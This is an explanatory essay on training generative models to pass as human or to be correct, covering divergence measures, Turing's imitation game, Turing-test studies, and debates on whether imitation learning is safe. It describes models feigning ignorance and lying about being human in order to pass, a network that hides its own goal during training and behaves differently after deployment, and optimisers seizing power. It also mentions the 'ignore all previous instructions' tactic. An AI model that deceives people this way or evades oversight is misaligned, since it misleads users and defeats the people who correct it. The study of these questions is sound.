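# Training Generative Models to Pass as Human or to Be Correct

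## Training objectives and the two targets

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound resembling its training examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on generative models of text, and related models draw pictures or restore damaged photographs. Developers choose a numerical score for the model's output, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model in many small steps to improve that score, so nobody writes the rules for good output by hand. The score may measure how closely the output resembles what people write or what cameras record, or it may measure whether the output is correct. People write down many true things, so a model that imitates them well will often be correct too, but where the examples are imprecise or mistaken, output that closely resembles them will be as well.

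### Generators, losses and rewards

A generator is a model that samples its output from a learned probability distribution, meaning an assignment of a probability to every possible output, with the probabilities adding up to one. For essays or photographs no one could print the full list, but the model can compute entries as it needs them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines a language model in these terms, as a function that computes the joint probability of a sequence of words, so that "the cat sat" comes out more probable than "sat cat the". The chain rule of probability breaks the job into steps:

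$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(w_j \mid w_{<j})$$

Here $w_j$ is the $j$th word of an $n$-word text, and $w_{<j}$ is everything before it. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word, then picks one at random using those probabilities. Strictly, each step produces a token, which may be a whole word or part of one. Because the choice is random, the same question can get different answers on different tries.

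Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains fitting with a coin, which is about the simplest generator there is. The coin lands heads in 17 of 20 tosses. If $p$ is the probability of heads, the probability of that result is $1140\,p^{17}(1-p)^3$, which is about 0.1% for a fair coin and peaks at about 24% when $p = 0.85$. Choosing the $p$ at the peak is called the method of maximum likelihood. In practice, people minimize the negative logarithm of the probability, and a quantity that training minimizes in this way is called a loss. The same idea applies to a large language model, though it has billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) where the coin has one. Fitting also has the same limitation in both cases. It matches the tosses observed, whether or not the coin is fair, and the loss doesn't measure how a coin ought to behave.

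A reward is a number that training pushes up. Minus a loss is a reward, so the more important difference is where the number comes from. The usual loss needs existing text to compare the model with, whereas a reward can score an attempt the model has just made, with no reference text. Rewards are appealing largely because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, recognising a good output is typically easier than producing one. "Objective" covers both losses and rewards.

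### How developers make a language model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens, including prose in many languages, software code and mathematics. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. The product is a base model, which can continue almost any document in the same style. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, says the base model has a great deal of knowledge but can do "almost nothing with it on command".

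Post-training covers everything after that and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the cross-entropy loss but applies it to example answers, so the model still imitates, but from a more select group of writers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. In the procedure that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to a prompt, people rank or compare them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the generator to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Anthropic uses crowd workers, engaged through data platforms, for this kind of preference selection. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers use this method because qualities such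 as politeness or tone are hard to specify as a single correct response that a model could copy.

Where a program can check the answer, developers can drop the human raters. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in the reinforcement-learning data had an unambiguous automatic check, so the developers dropped the raters and avoided using a reward model, whose noise might have swamped the training signal. A program or model that checks answers is called a verifier. One model can be trained on all of these objectives. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the settings for such a run on the small open model OLMo 2: cross-entropy on general text, cross-entropy on the assistant's side of example conversations, a method that learns directly from preference pairs without a reward model, and finally a reward equal to ten times the verifier's score.

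The change of objective is easy to see in chess. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained models on fast games between humans on the website Lichess, from a corpus of 54 billion tokens. A model that predicts such games well has to predict the blunders. After a round of fine-tuning, the models were trained on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the known solution and 0 otherwise, so a human-looking blunder received no reward. Learning to imitate humans was still useful because, as *What Broke & Why* stresses, reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that a model already makes. A model that had not learned from human play would find a full solution so rarely that there would be almost nothing to reward.

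### The two targets

$P$ is the distribution of human or real outputs, and $Q$ is the generator's. The indistinguishability target is $Q = P$, or $Q$ close enough to $P$ that no judge can tell their samples apart. For pictures, $P$ is the distribution of real photographs. For text, it is less clear what $P$ is. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, argues that there is no canonical distribution of human prose, because a schoolchild in an exam and a mathematician proving a lemma are hardly samples from one stable source. The target is therefore undefined for text until somebody chooses whose writing counts. The chosen writers need not be typical, and Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, allow the reference distribution to come from experts.

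The correctness target needs a scoring rule with access to the truth. Let $g(c, r)$ be the score of response $r$ to prompt $c$. The target is to make the expected score as high as possible:

$$S(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim Q(\cdot \mid c)}\,[\,g(c, r)\,]$$

The simplest rule scores a right answer 1 and anything else 0, which makes $S$ the fraction of right answers. For a restored photograph, the rule might instead penalise the difference between the restoration and the actual scene. Either way, $S$ is an average, so a generator maximises it by putting all its probability on the best-scoring response to each prompt. A generator that matches $P$ can't do this unless people all give that response themselves. Human ratings fit neither definition exactly, because a reward model predicts what raters like, which matches the truth only as far as the raters can check it.

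How far $Q$ is from $P$ also needs a measure. One is total variation, which lecture notes from the University of Washington's *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025) define as the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. It equals half the summed differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_{A} |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{x} |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

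An event here is any set of outputs, such as all essays that open with a question. Total variation is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no output can come from both.

Its use is that it fixes how well the best possible judge can do. Toss a fair coin, and show the judge one sample from $P$ on heads or one from $Q$ on tails. The judge's whole strategy comes down to a set $A$ of outputs that get the verdict "human". The chance of a right verdict is

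$$\tfrac{1}{2}P(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - Q(A)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + P(A) - Q(A)\bigr)$$

The best judge picks the $A$ that maximizes $P(A) - Q(A)$, which is the set of outputs more probable under $P$ than under $Q$. This maximum is the total variation, $\mathrm{TV}$, so the best judge is right $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$ of the time. Schnell derives the same result from the judge's errors and concludes that no detector can exceed this limit, because it comes from the overlap of the distributions.

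Training works more directly with another measure, the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler):

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In words: draw samples from $P$, note for each how many times more probable it is under $P$ than under $Q$, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero only when the distributions agree, has no upper limit, and generally changes if $P$ and $Q$ swap places. Lowering the cross-entropy on human text lowers the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, and Pinsker's inequality turns a small KL divergence into a small total variation:

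$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}$$

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) concludes from this that AI text will be detectable only until models get close enough to human writing. The inequality is sound, but the forecast holds only if the divergence keeps falling towards zero. Post-training rewards do not push it towards zero and can easily increase it.

### Turing's computer and the value of pi

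In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed judging machines by imitation, long before anyone could train one on human text. In his game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, and then a machine takes the man's part. Turing considers the objection that a digital computer could never mimic the nervous system, because the nervous system is continuous and the computer moves in discrete jumps. He replies using a simpler continuous system, the differential analyser, a calculating machine that gave slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would answer, but it could give the right sort of answer. Asked for pi, it might choose at random among five values, using probabilities that Turing made up as an illustration.

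If the analyser does give its answers in those proportions, we can compare a computer that matches it with one that always gives the best available value.

| Answer | Analyser, and the matching computer | Computer that always answers 3.14 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.12 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3.13 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3.14 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 3.15 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 3.16 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

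The matching computer is at total variation 0 from the analyser, so even the best judge can only guess, but it gives the best answer just 55% of the time. The other computer always gives the best answer. Its answer probabilities differ from the analyser's by a total of 0.90, so the total variation is half that, 0.45, and the best judge is right $(1 + 0.45)/2 = 72.5\%$ of the time from a single answer. This judge says "computer" on hearing 3.14 and "analyser" on hearing anything else, which is always right about the computer and right about the analyser 45% of the time. If the judge may ask five times and the answers are independent, the judge's accuracy rises to about 97.5%, because the analyser would say 3.14 five times in a row only about 5% of the time.

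The matching computer also does worse than the constant one when answers are scored by their distance from pi rather than as right or wrong. Its average error is 0.0064, compared with 0.0016. The matching computer could calculate pi to any number of decimal places, but it gives 3.12 because the analyser sometimes would. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing has the machine make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic for the same reason.

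Many generators allow settings in between through an adjustable temperature $t$, which raises each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $t = 1$ the probabilities stay the same, and as $t$ nears 0 the computer says 3.14 almost every time. At $t = 0.7$ it would say 3.14 about 69% of the time, and the best judge would be right about 57% of the time.

Hashimoto and colleagues measured something similar on real text, using a model that writes news headlines. They had crowd workers rate how typical each headline seemed, then built a classifier to separate the human headlines from the model's. At temperature 0.7, a classifier using only those ratings was wrong 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When it also used the model's probability for each headline, it was wrong 13% of the time. At temperature 1, the error rates were 29% and about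 27%. Lowering the temperature made the headlines more convincing to people but much easier to detect for a classifier that also had the model's probabilities. This happened because human judges see what a model writes but not what it never writes. Someone shown one excellent sentence, for example, could not tell that the model never produces any other.

Experiments with human judges therefore give a lower bound on how detectable a generator is. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test held in Finland in which judges identified 17 of 36 correctly, got 16 wrong and were undecided on 3. The model passed, and the judges did no better than chance. This result falls far short of showing that total variation is zero, and 36 games is a small sample.

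### Hallucination, calibration and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. In an image, it is realistic content that the actual scene did not contain, such as a crisp number on a license plate that the camera never resolved. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Gibberish is an error but not a hallucination, because it isn't plausible, and it does far less harm because nobody believes it. Lack of knowledge is a common cause of hallucinations but not part of the definition, so the matching computer's 3.12 is also a hallucination.

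Calibration is agreement between the probabilities that a model states or implies and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster. On days with a 70% forecast, it should rain about 70% of the time. Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy, since a forecaster who quotes the long-run average every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A generator's implied probabilities are also easy to misread. The matching computer gives 3.14 a probability of 0.55, but that number describes the analyser's scatter, not 55% confidence that 3.14 is the best two-decimal value of pi.

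Abstention is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A model that always abstains never hallucinates, as Kalai and colleagues note, so a low rate of falsehoods means little without the rate of answers. An imitator should abstain about as often as the people it imitates. Under the correctness target, how often a model should abstain depends on the scoring rule. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, abstaining never scores better than guessing. If a right answer still earns 1 but a wrong answer loses a point and an abstention scores 0, abstaining is better whenever the chance of being right is below one half.

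## Choosing between passing as human and being correct

On easy questions, a developer doesn't have to choose between passing as human and being correct. Nearly every adult asked for seven plus five will say "twelve", so a generator that matches people and one that is always right give almost the same answers. The same goes for capital cities, common spellings and the boiling point of water.

For harder questions, the definitions give a rough price. Suppose a fraction $a$ of people answer a question correctly. A generator that matches people exactly is then right a fraction $a$ of the time. A generator that is always right never gives the wrong answers that people give, so its total variation from people is at least $1 - a$, and the best judge, on seeing a single answer, is right at least this often:

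$$\frac{1 + (1 - a)}{2} = 1 - \frac{a}{2}$$

If 99% of people get the question right, a judge may do no better than 50.5% at telling a machine that is always right from a person. If only 20% of people get it right, the judge can tell the two apart 90% of the time. Turing's analyser, with $a = 0.55$, falls between these cases. These percentages are minimums because the machine may also phrase its right answers in ways that people don't.

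### When the targets part

Human error is only one reason that passing as human and being correct can require different outputs. The difference also depends on what people don't know and on whether the model knows more or less than they do.

| Situation | Output that matches people | Output that aims at correctness |
|---|---|---|
| People know the answer and state it | The right answer | The right answer |
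| People make mistakes | The same mistakes, equally often | The right answer |
| Neither people nor the model know | The human mixture of guesses and "I don't know" | A guess or an abstention, depending on the scoring rule |
| The model knows more than people | Feigned ignorance | The right answer |
| The model knows less than people | An answer in the human manner, often false | An abstention, or a slower route to the answer |

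One system can be in all of these situations within a single conversation. A chatbot can recite the fortieth digit of pi, which almost no stranger could, but it may not know the weather outside, which almost any stranger could check through a window. To pass as human, it has to pretend not to know the digit and make up an answer about the weather.

In the last row, the model knows less than people do, so it can't imitate them perfectly because it lacks the facts that make their answers true. It can only come close, and what counts as close depends on how the developer measures the distance. In the other rows, the developer could in principle have a perfect imitator but might not want one.

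### Fiction, style and simulated people

Imitation is the right aim for a good deal of writing. A novelist may need a scene in which a flustered shopkeeper miscounts the change. Someone who wants help with a letter may want it to sound like her other letters, including the run-on sentences. A medical student practising how to break bad news needs a simulated patient who misunderstands things and changes the subject, because one who calmly recites the textbook would be unrealistic.

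In these cases, an output is correct if it matches the distribution of human responses. Suppose a polling company uses a model to try out a new questionnaire, and 30% of real respondents would misread the fourth question. A simulation in which everyone reads it correctly also fails the correctness standard, because the company asked how people would respond. Some researchers apply the same reasoning when they propose using models to predict what a human would answer where trainers can't check the answers themselves.

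Whether human-sounding text misleads readers depends largely on whether they know what they are reading. "I grew up by the sea and still can't swim" is fine as a character's line in a story, but if a chatbot writes it to a stranger who thinks the chatbot is a person, it is a false statement that the stranger has good reason to believe.

### Turing's wrong sum

Turing's paper contains an easily missed example of the imitation target. One of the specimen questions for his game is a request to add 34957 to 70764. After a pause of about 30 seconds, the witness replies 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. This is a very human mistake, because the tens column comes to twelve and forgetting to carry the one into the hundreds column gives 105621.

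Turing doesn't comment on the error or say whether a person or a machine is replying, so it may be a misprint. But later in the paper he considers the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes chosen to confuse the interrogator. He adds that a machine with a genuine fault would probably give itself away by making the wrong sort of mistake. An interrogator might believe that a person had dropped a carry after working for half a minute, but wouldn't believe that a person had answered 905721.

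The other sample replies are just as human. When the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry, which most people could honestly say. Given an easy chess position, the witness correctly finds checkmate in one move after 15 seconds.

Turing notes that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately expose a man who tried to pass as a machine. A machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does, and fail the game for that reason. Turing grants that this objection to the game is "a very strong one", but sets it aside because it wouldn't matter for a machine that did pass. That is reasonable if the question is whether any machine could think, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a particular machine should add correctly.

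He also assumed, without analysing the game, that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give. He thought any better strategy was unlikely to make much difference, and seventy-five years later there are data on whether it does.

### What makes a chatbot pass

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators use a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to pick the human. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. They took turns as interrogator and human witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

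Each language model played with one of two prompts. The basic prompt explained the rules, supplied some recent news, and told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose this character after testing five prompts and seven models. Some games used ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

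The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human. A program whose conversations had the same distribution as the humans' conversations would win 50% of games.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta), persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
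| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |

The prompt mattered at least as much as the model. Changing only the prompt took GPT-4.5 from winning about one game in three to winning nearly three in four. With the basic prompt, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Evidently the model could act like a convincing person but needed to be told what sort of person would convince.

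Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 Prolific workers to see whether more time would help the interrogators. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, against 17% for ELIZA. Tripling the time therefore made little difference, at least for these interrogators. But Prolific workers had also been easier to fool than the undergraduates in the short games, and the undergraduates, who could quiz each other about campus life, did not play the long version.

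The evidence that LLaMa passes is weaker than the evidence for GPT-4.5. Among undergraduates, it won 49 of 108 games. That isn't significantly below half, but with so few games, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. At the lower end, interrogators would identify it nearly two times in three. A small or careless experiment is more likely to find that interrogators do no better than chance. The ELIZA games rule out complete carelessness, but interrogators could still have a modest ability to detect LLaMa.

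GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, whereas a perfect copy of a human would have won half. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right about GPT-4.5 nearly three times in four, so its conversations were statistically distinguishable from human ones. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ from each other too. If two real people competed, one might regularly seem more human than the other, and nobody would conclude that the winner was a machine. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, but it changes what passing means. In their account, the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or how badly it fits the interrogator's idea of an AI. They even suggest that the human witnesses might have caught up if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old. Turing therefore seems to have been wrong to assume that a machine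 does best by answering as a person naturally would, since that wins only half the games and matching the interrogator's expectations can win more.

The interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in just 12% of games. They made small talk in 61% and probed opinions, feelings or humour in 50%. When explaining their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Some picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. The most accurate verdicts came with rarely used strategies, such as typing nonsense or ordering the witness to ignore all previous instructions. The undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific workers and were harder to fool, but they also did better with nearly every other strategy.

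Some interrogators judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something "that any AI should know", and verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate. To pass as human, a model that knows a great deal therefore has to feign ignorance about whatever most people don't know. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Jones lists fallibility among the human traits that the models can display, and Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing off what they knew.

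Fallibility probably helped, but the experiment supports this less firmly than Bergen's explanation suggests. If verdicts that cited ignorance were unusually accurate, then the witness who seemed ignorant was usually the real human, so people were more convincing than the models in this respect. The persona prompt also changed the tone, slang and personality of the messages. Measuring how much the mistakes contributed would require keeping the character fixed and varying only the error rate.

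To pass, a model must also lie about itself, not just make occasional arithmetic mistakes. Interrogators most often asked witnesses about their jobs or their day, and a program has no job or daily life, so it can't answer truthfully and still pass. Jones describes the test, from the model's side, as a game about lying. A model trained to be correct would say that it is an AI and fail immediately.

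### The safety case for imitation

Outside fiction and simulation, the most serious argument for imitation is about safety. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would let everyone die. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a human, so training that strongly rewards being indistinguishable from humans discourages catastrophic behaviour. Rewarding results gives no such protection, because a plan that works can score well even if no human would carry it out.

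The fact that nobody has taken over the world is weak evidence that human motives are safe at any level of ability, because nobody has had the power to do it, and some people would surely use that power if they had it. A system that strictly imitated people would be safe partly because it would have human limits as well as human motives, so it could no more take over the world than the people it copied could. The same limits would keep it from doing anything else people can't do, including being more correct than they are.

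Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, raised a related worry in a December 2025 talk. He thinks training on so much human text may well give AI systems rather human-like personalities. This could help if it makes decent behaviour easier to bring out. It could also do harm, because an AI's situation would be bizarre for a human, and some precautions people want to take with AI would be unethical if the subject were a person. A human-like system might react to them as a person would. He also doesn't find the thought of a human with unlimited power reassuring.

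Several writers have argued that an imitator could be dangerous even if its target is safe, and Cohen and Hutter answer six of these arguments. In one of them, David Krueger notes that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", with all the human's habits and blind spots. Because learning methods tend to favour simple explanations, the imitator might learn the simpler rule, and the best possible way to achieve almost anything could include seizing power first so that nobody interferes.

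Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to account for all of its training data. No human has ever planned anything so thoroughly that it involved taking over the world, so even the most careful human work looks nothing like optimal planning. A rule that fit the data but still produced optimal planning would have to be "act like a human, except in these special contexts", which is more complicated than "act like a human". They also find it odd to imagine a system clever enough to conquer the world but unable to tell a human plan from an optimal one. This seems convincing for a learner that has finished learning and is working in familiar situations. It is less convincing for a network halfway through training, which might learn to plan in general before it learns how people cut their planning short. It is also less convincing in unfamiliar situations, where the data don't determine which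 rule is right.

Hubinger and colleagues gave a different argument, originally about reinforcement learning. Part of a network might develop its own goal. If this part understood that it was in training, it would have a reason to imitate humans perfectly, so that training would leave it unchanged, and to behave differently after deployment. Good imitation during training would then not be evidence that the system would continue to imitate humans well.

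Cohen and Hutter make two arguments against this. First, training keeps a part of the network only if it helps to predict human behaviour, and it can do that without any notion of a world that continues after the prediction. There is therefore no particular reason for it to acquire beliefs about its own future use. Second, since the network's output matches what a human would do, a part other than the scheming one must be working out how a human would act. During training, the scheming part only approves the result every time, which adds nothing to the prediction. Each training update adjusts the network to predict better, so over time training should put those idle parameters to more useful work.

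This second point is clever, but Cohen and Hutter admit that it is "not a knockdown argument". It depends on how the network is built. If both parts share the same parameters, or the network runs the same parameters repeatedly, it is less clear that the scheming part is idle, and they have to fall back on the claim that a double purpose would gradually disappear. Hubinger and colleagues argued only that such deception might happen. The reply makes such deception less plausible for pure imitators but doesn't rule it out.

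Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) also make a formal version of the safety case in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They study an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can ask the human demonstrator to take over. It deliberately underestimates the probability of every action, so the probabilities add up to less than one, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability has an upper limit when the imitator acts instead. The requests for help also quickly become rarer. The result covers any unlikely event, so nobody has to list the dangerous ones in advance.

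None of this automatically applies to current chatbots, because they aren't pure imitators. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leading language models were trained with reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for straying from a model that only predicts. The penalty could in principle preserve the safety of imitation, but the predictor is uncertain about what a human would do in an unusual situation, so it gives some probability to actions that the trusted human would never take. The penalty for those actions is therefore too small to stop a capable system that gains reward from them.

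*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes penalising distance from the imitator that underestimates probabilities and asks for help. Roughly, the rule changes from avoiding what a person would certainly never do to avoiding what a person might never do. But if the cautious imitator is unsure enough, it may give every action a probability of zero, and then no behaviour counts as close to it. People may also have to keep answering its requests for help for as long as it runs.

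### When the machine cannot copy the human

The safety case assumes that an advanced imitator imitates well. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training from human feedback, questions this assumption in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. He starts with some sympathy for what he calls a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and does it. If it works, it rules out elaborate schemes to take over the world, for reasons that are easy to understand. He also doesn't think the system would be strictly limited to human skill, because it could imitate a person working with help from other AI systems.

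Christiano objects that machines are better than people at some things and worse at others, so any rich domain will include human behaviour that they can't reproduce. He gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over, and this looks nearly identical to the human's failure. Christiano claims that under many natural definitions of the best imitation, the robot should fail every time.

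This can be checked by comparing the human's distribution $H$ with the robot's distribution $R$ over three outcomes: a fast stack, a slow stack and a failure. The only free choice is how often the robot fails. The table gives the divergences in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences of $H$ and $R$ from their even mixture.

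| Measure | Robot fails 5% | Robot fails 50% | Robot always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Chance that robot and human do the same thing | 0.25% | 2.5% | 5% |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R \,\Vert\, H)$ | infinite | infinite | 3.0 |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H \,\Vert\, R)$ | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.658 | 0.609 | 0.593 |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

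Christiano is right about the chance of doing the same thing, if the human and the robot act independently. Failure is the only outcome they share, so they match more often when the robot fails more. He is also right about the KL divergence from the robot to the human. The human never stacks slowly, so any chance of a slow success makes this divergence infinite. Only a robot that always fails has a finite divergence, which is $\ln(1/0.05) = \ln 20$, or about 3.0 nats. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, and it also falls steadily as the robot fails more.

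Pretraining lowers the KL divergence in the other order, from the human to the robot. This divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never stacks fast. But language models don't give anything a probability of exactly zero, so suppose the robot has a fixed one-in-a-million chance of a fast stack. The divergence is then finite, and the human's successes add the same large amount to it however the robot divides the remaining probability between slow stacks and failures. The human's failures add the least when the robot fails as often as possible. Going from 5% failure to nearly 100% lowers the divergence by about 0.15 nats. This small improvement comes entirely from giving up on slow stacks, which never appear in the human data.

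Total variation is the exception. It stays at 0.95 for every failure rate from 5% up, so the best judge is right 97.5% of the time after a single trial, whether the robot fails 5% of the time or always. These failure rates remain equally hard to detect over more trials, because the only sequences that both the human and the robot could produce are those in which every trial fails. So Christiano is wrong that constant failure makes the robot uniquely hard to tell from the human, at least for a good judge. A developer could minimise total variation and then choose the tied policy with the highest success rate, which would produce a robot that succeeds 95% of the time, like the human, but slowly. However, minimising total variation alone wouldn't select that policy over the others, and a robot that always succeeded would score worse, at 1.0.

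The user wants the slow stack, which the human never does. The same thing can happen with text. A pharmacist may know the usual dose of a drug by heart and type it straight out, with an occasional slip. Suppose a model doesn't know the dose but can look it up or say that it isn't sure. The pharmacist does neither, whereas a fluent wrong number looks exactly like one of the pharmacist's slips.

This example doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter, because their claim was only about extinction, and a robot that drops blocks all day is useless but won't cause that. It does undermine the simpler claim that an imitator never does anything its user wouldn't do. If the machine can't fully match the human, its behaviour depends on how it approximates the human, and a closer approximation may be worse. Christiano adds that users shouldn't want an imitator to be limited to what they would do, since it then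 couldn't stack the blocks slowly.

### Meeting the machine halfway

One solution is to stop imitating and maximise an objective, such as a rater's score for how well the robot carried out the intended behaviour. Christiano considers this sensible, but it brings back the risks of maximisation that made imitation attractive. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, he proposes instead that the human do the task in a way the machine can copy.

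The proposal involves Hugh, a human, Arthur, an AI system that is learning the task, and Eva, another AI system that looks at the work of the other two and guesses who did which. Arthur tries to make Eva mistake its work for Hugh's. Hugh tries to make Eva mistake his work for Arthur's, but he has to complete the task every time. Eva has to be able to tell success from failure, but nobody has to write down a definition of success.

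In the blocks example, Eva would soon notice that the fast stacks are Hugh's. Hugh would then slow down to ten seconds and take care not to knock the pile over. Failing would now give Arthur away, because Hugh never fails, but a slow stack would look exactly like Hugh's. If both settle on stacking slowly and without failures, every divergence in the table is zero and the success rate is 100%. Arthur is still only imitating Hugh, but Hugh has changed how he stacks.

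Christiano also sees a safety advantage in this, because the participants are only trying to win a guessing game, not to bring about any particular result in the world. A catastrophic action would be an easy way for Arthur to lose, since Hugh wouldn't take one. Once the system is in use, Hugh needn't take part in every decision. Occasionally, the system would pause before carrying out Arthur's chosen action, Hugh would choose his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva would try to tell the two apart. Arthur would gain a point if she guessed wrong and lose one if she guessed right.

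The method only works for tasks that Hugh and Arthur can both do in some common way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur can't learn to move at all, even though both can move. Christiano accepts that what they can do in common may be much less than what either can do alone. To get further, he would use the resulting system to help train a better one, but he says he is less sure that this would work. In practice, Hugh also has to understand Eva's judgments well enough to adapt to them, and Eva and Arthur have to stay roughly equal in ability, or the game stops working.

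For a chatbot, a compromise might be to have the people who write example answers look up each fact with the chatbot's own search tool, even if they already know it. The chatbot could then copy the search as well as the sentence that follows it. This would help with facts the writers can find, but not with questions they can't answer themselves.

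## Training on human text

Hugh can slow down for the robot because he knows that it is learning from him. Most people whose writing is used in pretraining wrote for other readers, and nobody asked them to adapt it for a machine. The model has to predict what they wrote, including their mistakes.

### What next-word prediction rewards

Suppose a training passage reads "Bulls charge at the cape because of its movement". The model takes the text up to and including "its" as input and gives a probability to each word that might follow. If "movement" gets 0.3, the loss for that word is $-\ln 0.3$, about 1.2 nats. If it gets 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Training then adjusts the parameters to make "movement" slightly more probable after those words, and does the same for the word at every other position in the passage.

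By the chain rule, these losses add up to the loss for the whole passage:

$$-\log Q(\text{text}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log Q(w_j \mid w_{<j})$$

Kalai and colleagues think people make too much of the "autocomplete" label, since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

The cross-entropy is the average of this loss over the distribution $P$ of human text:

$$H(P, Q) = -\sum_x P(x) \log Q(x)$$

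To find the $Q$ that makes it smallest, subtract the loss of a model that matches the text exactly:

$$H(P, Q) - H(P, P) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

$H(P,P)$ is the entropy of the text, which depends on how varied people's writing is and not on the model. The KL divergence can't be negative, because $\ln u \le u - 1$ for every positive $u$. Summing over the texts that people might actually write,

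$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \le \sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} - 1\right) = \sum_x Q(x) - 1 \le 0$$

The first inequality becomes an equality only if $Q(x) = P(x)$ for all of these texts, so the loss reaches its minimum only when the model's distribution equals that of the text. A real model only gets close, because an exact match would require an impractical amount of data. The remaining mismatch causes errors even when the text contains none.

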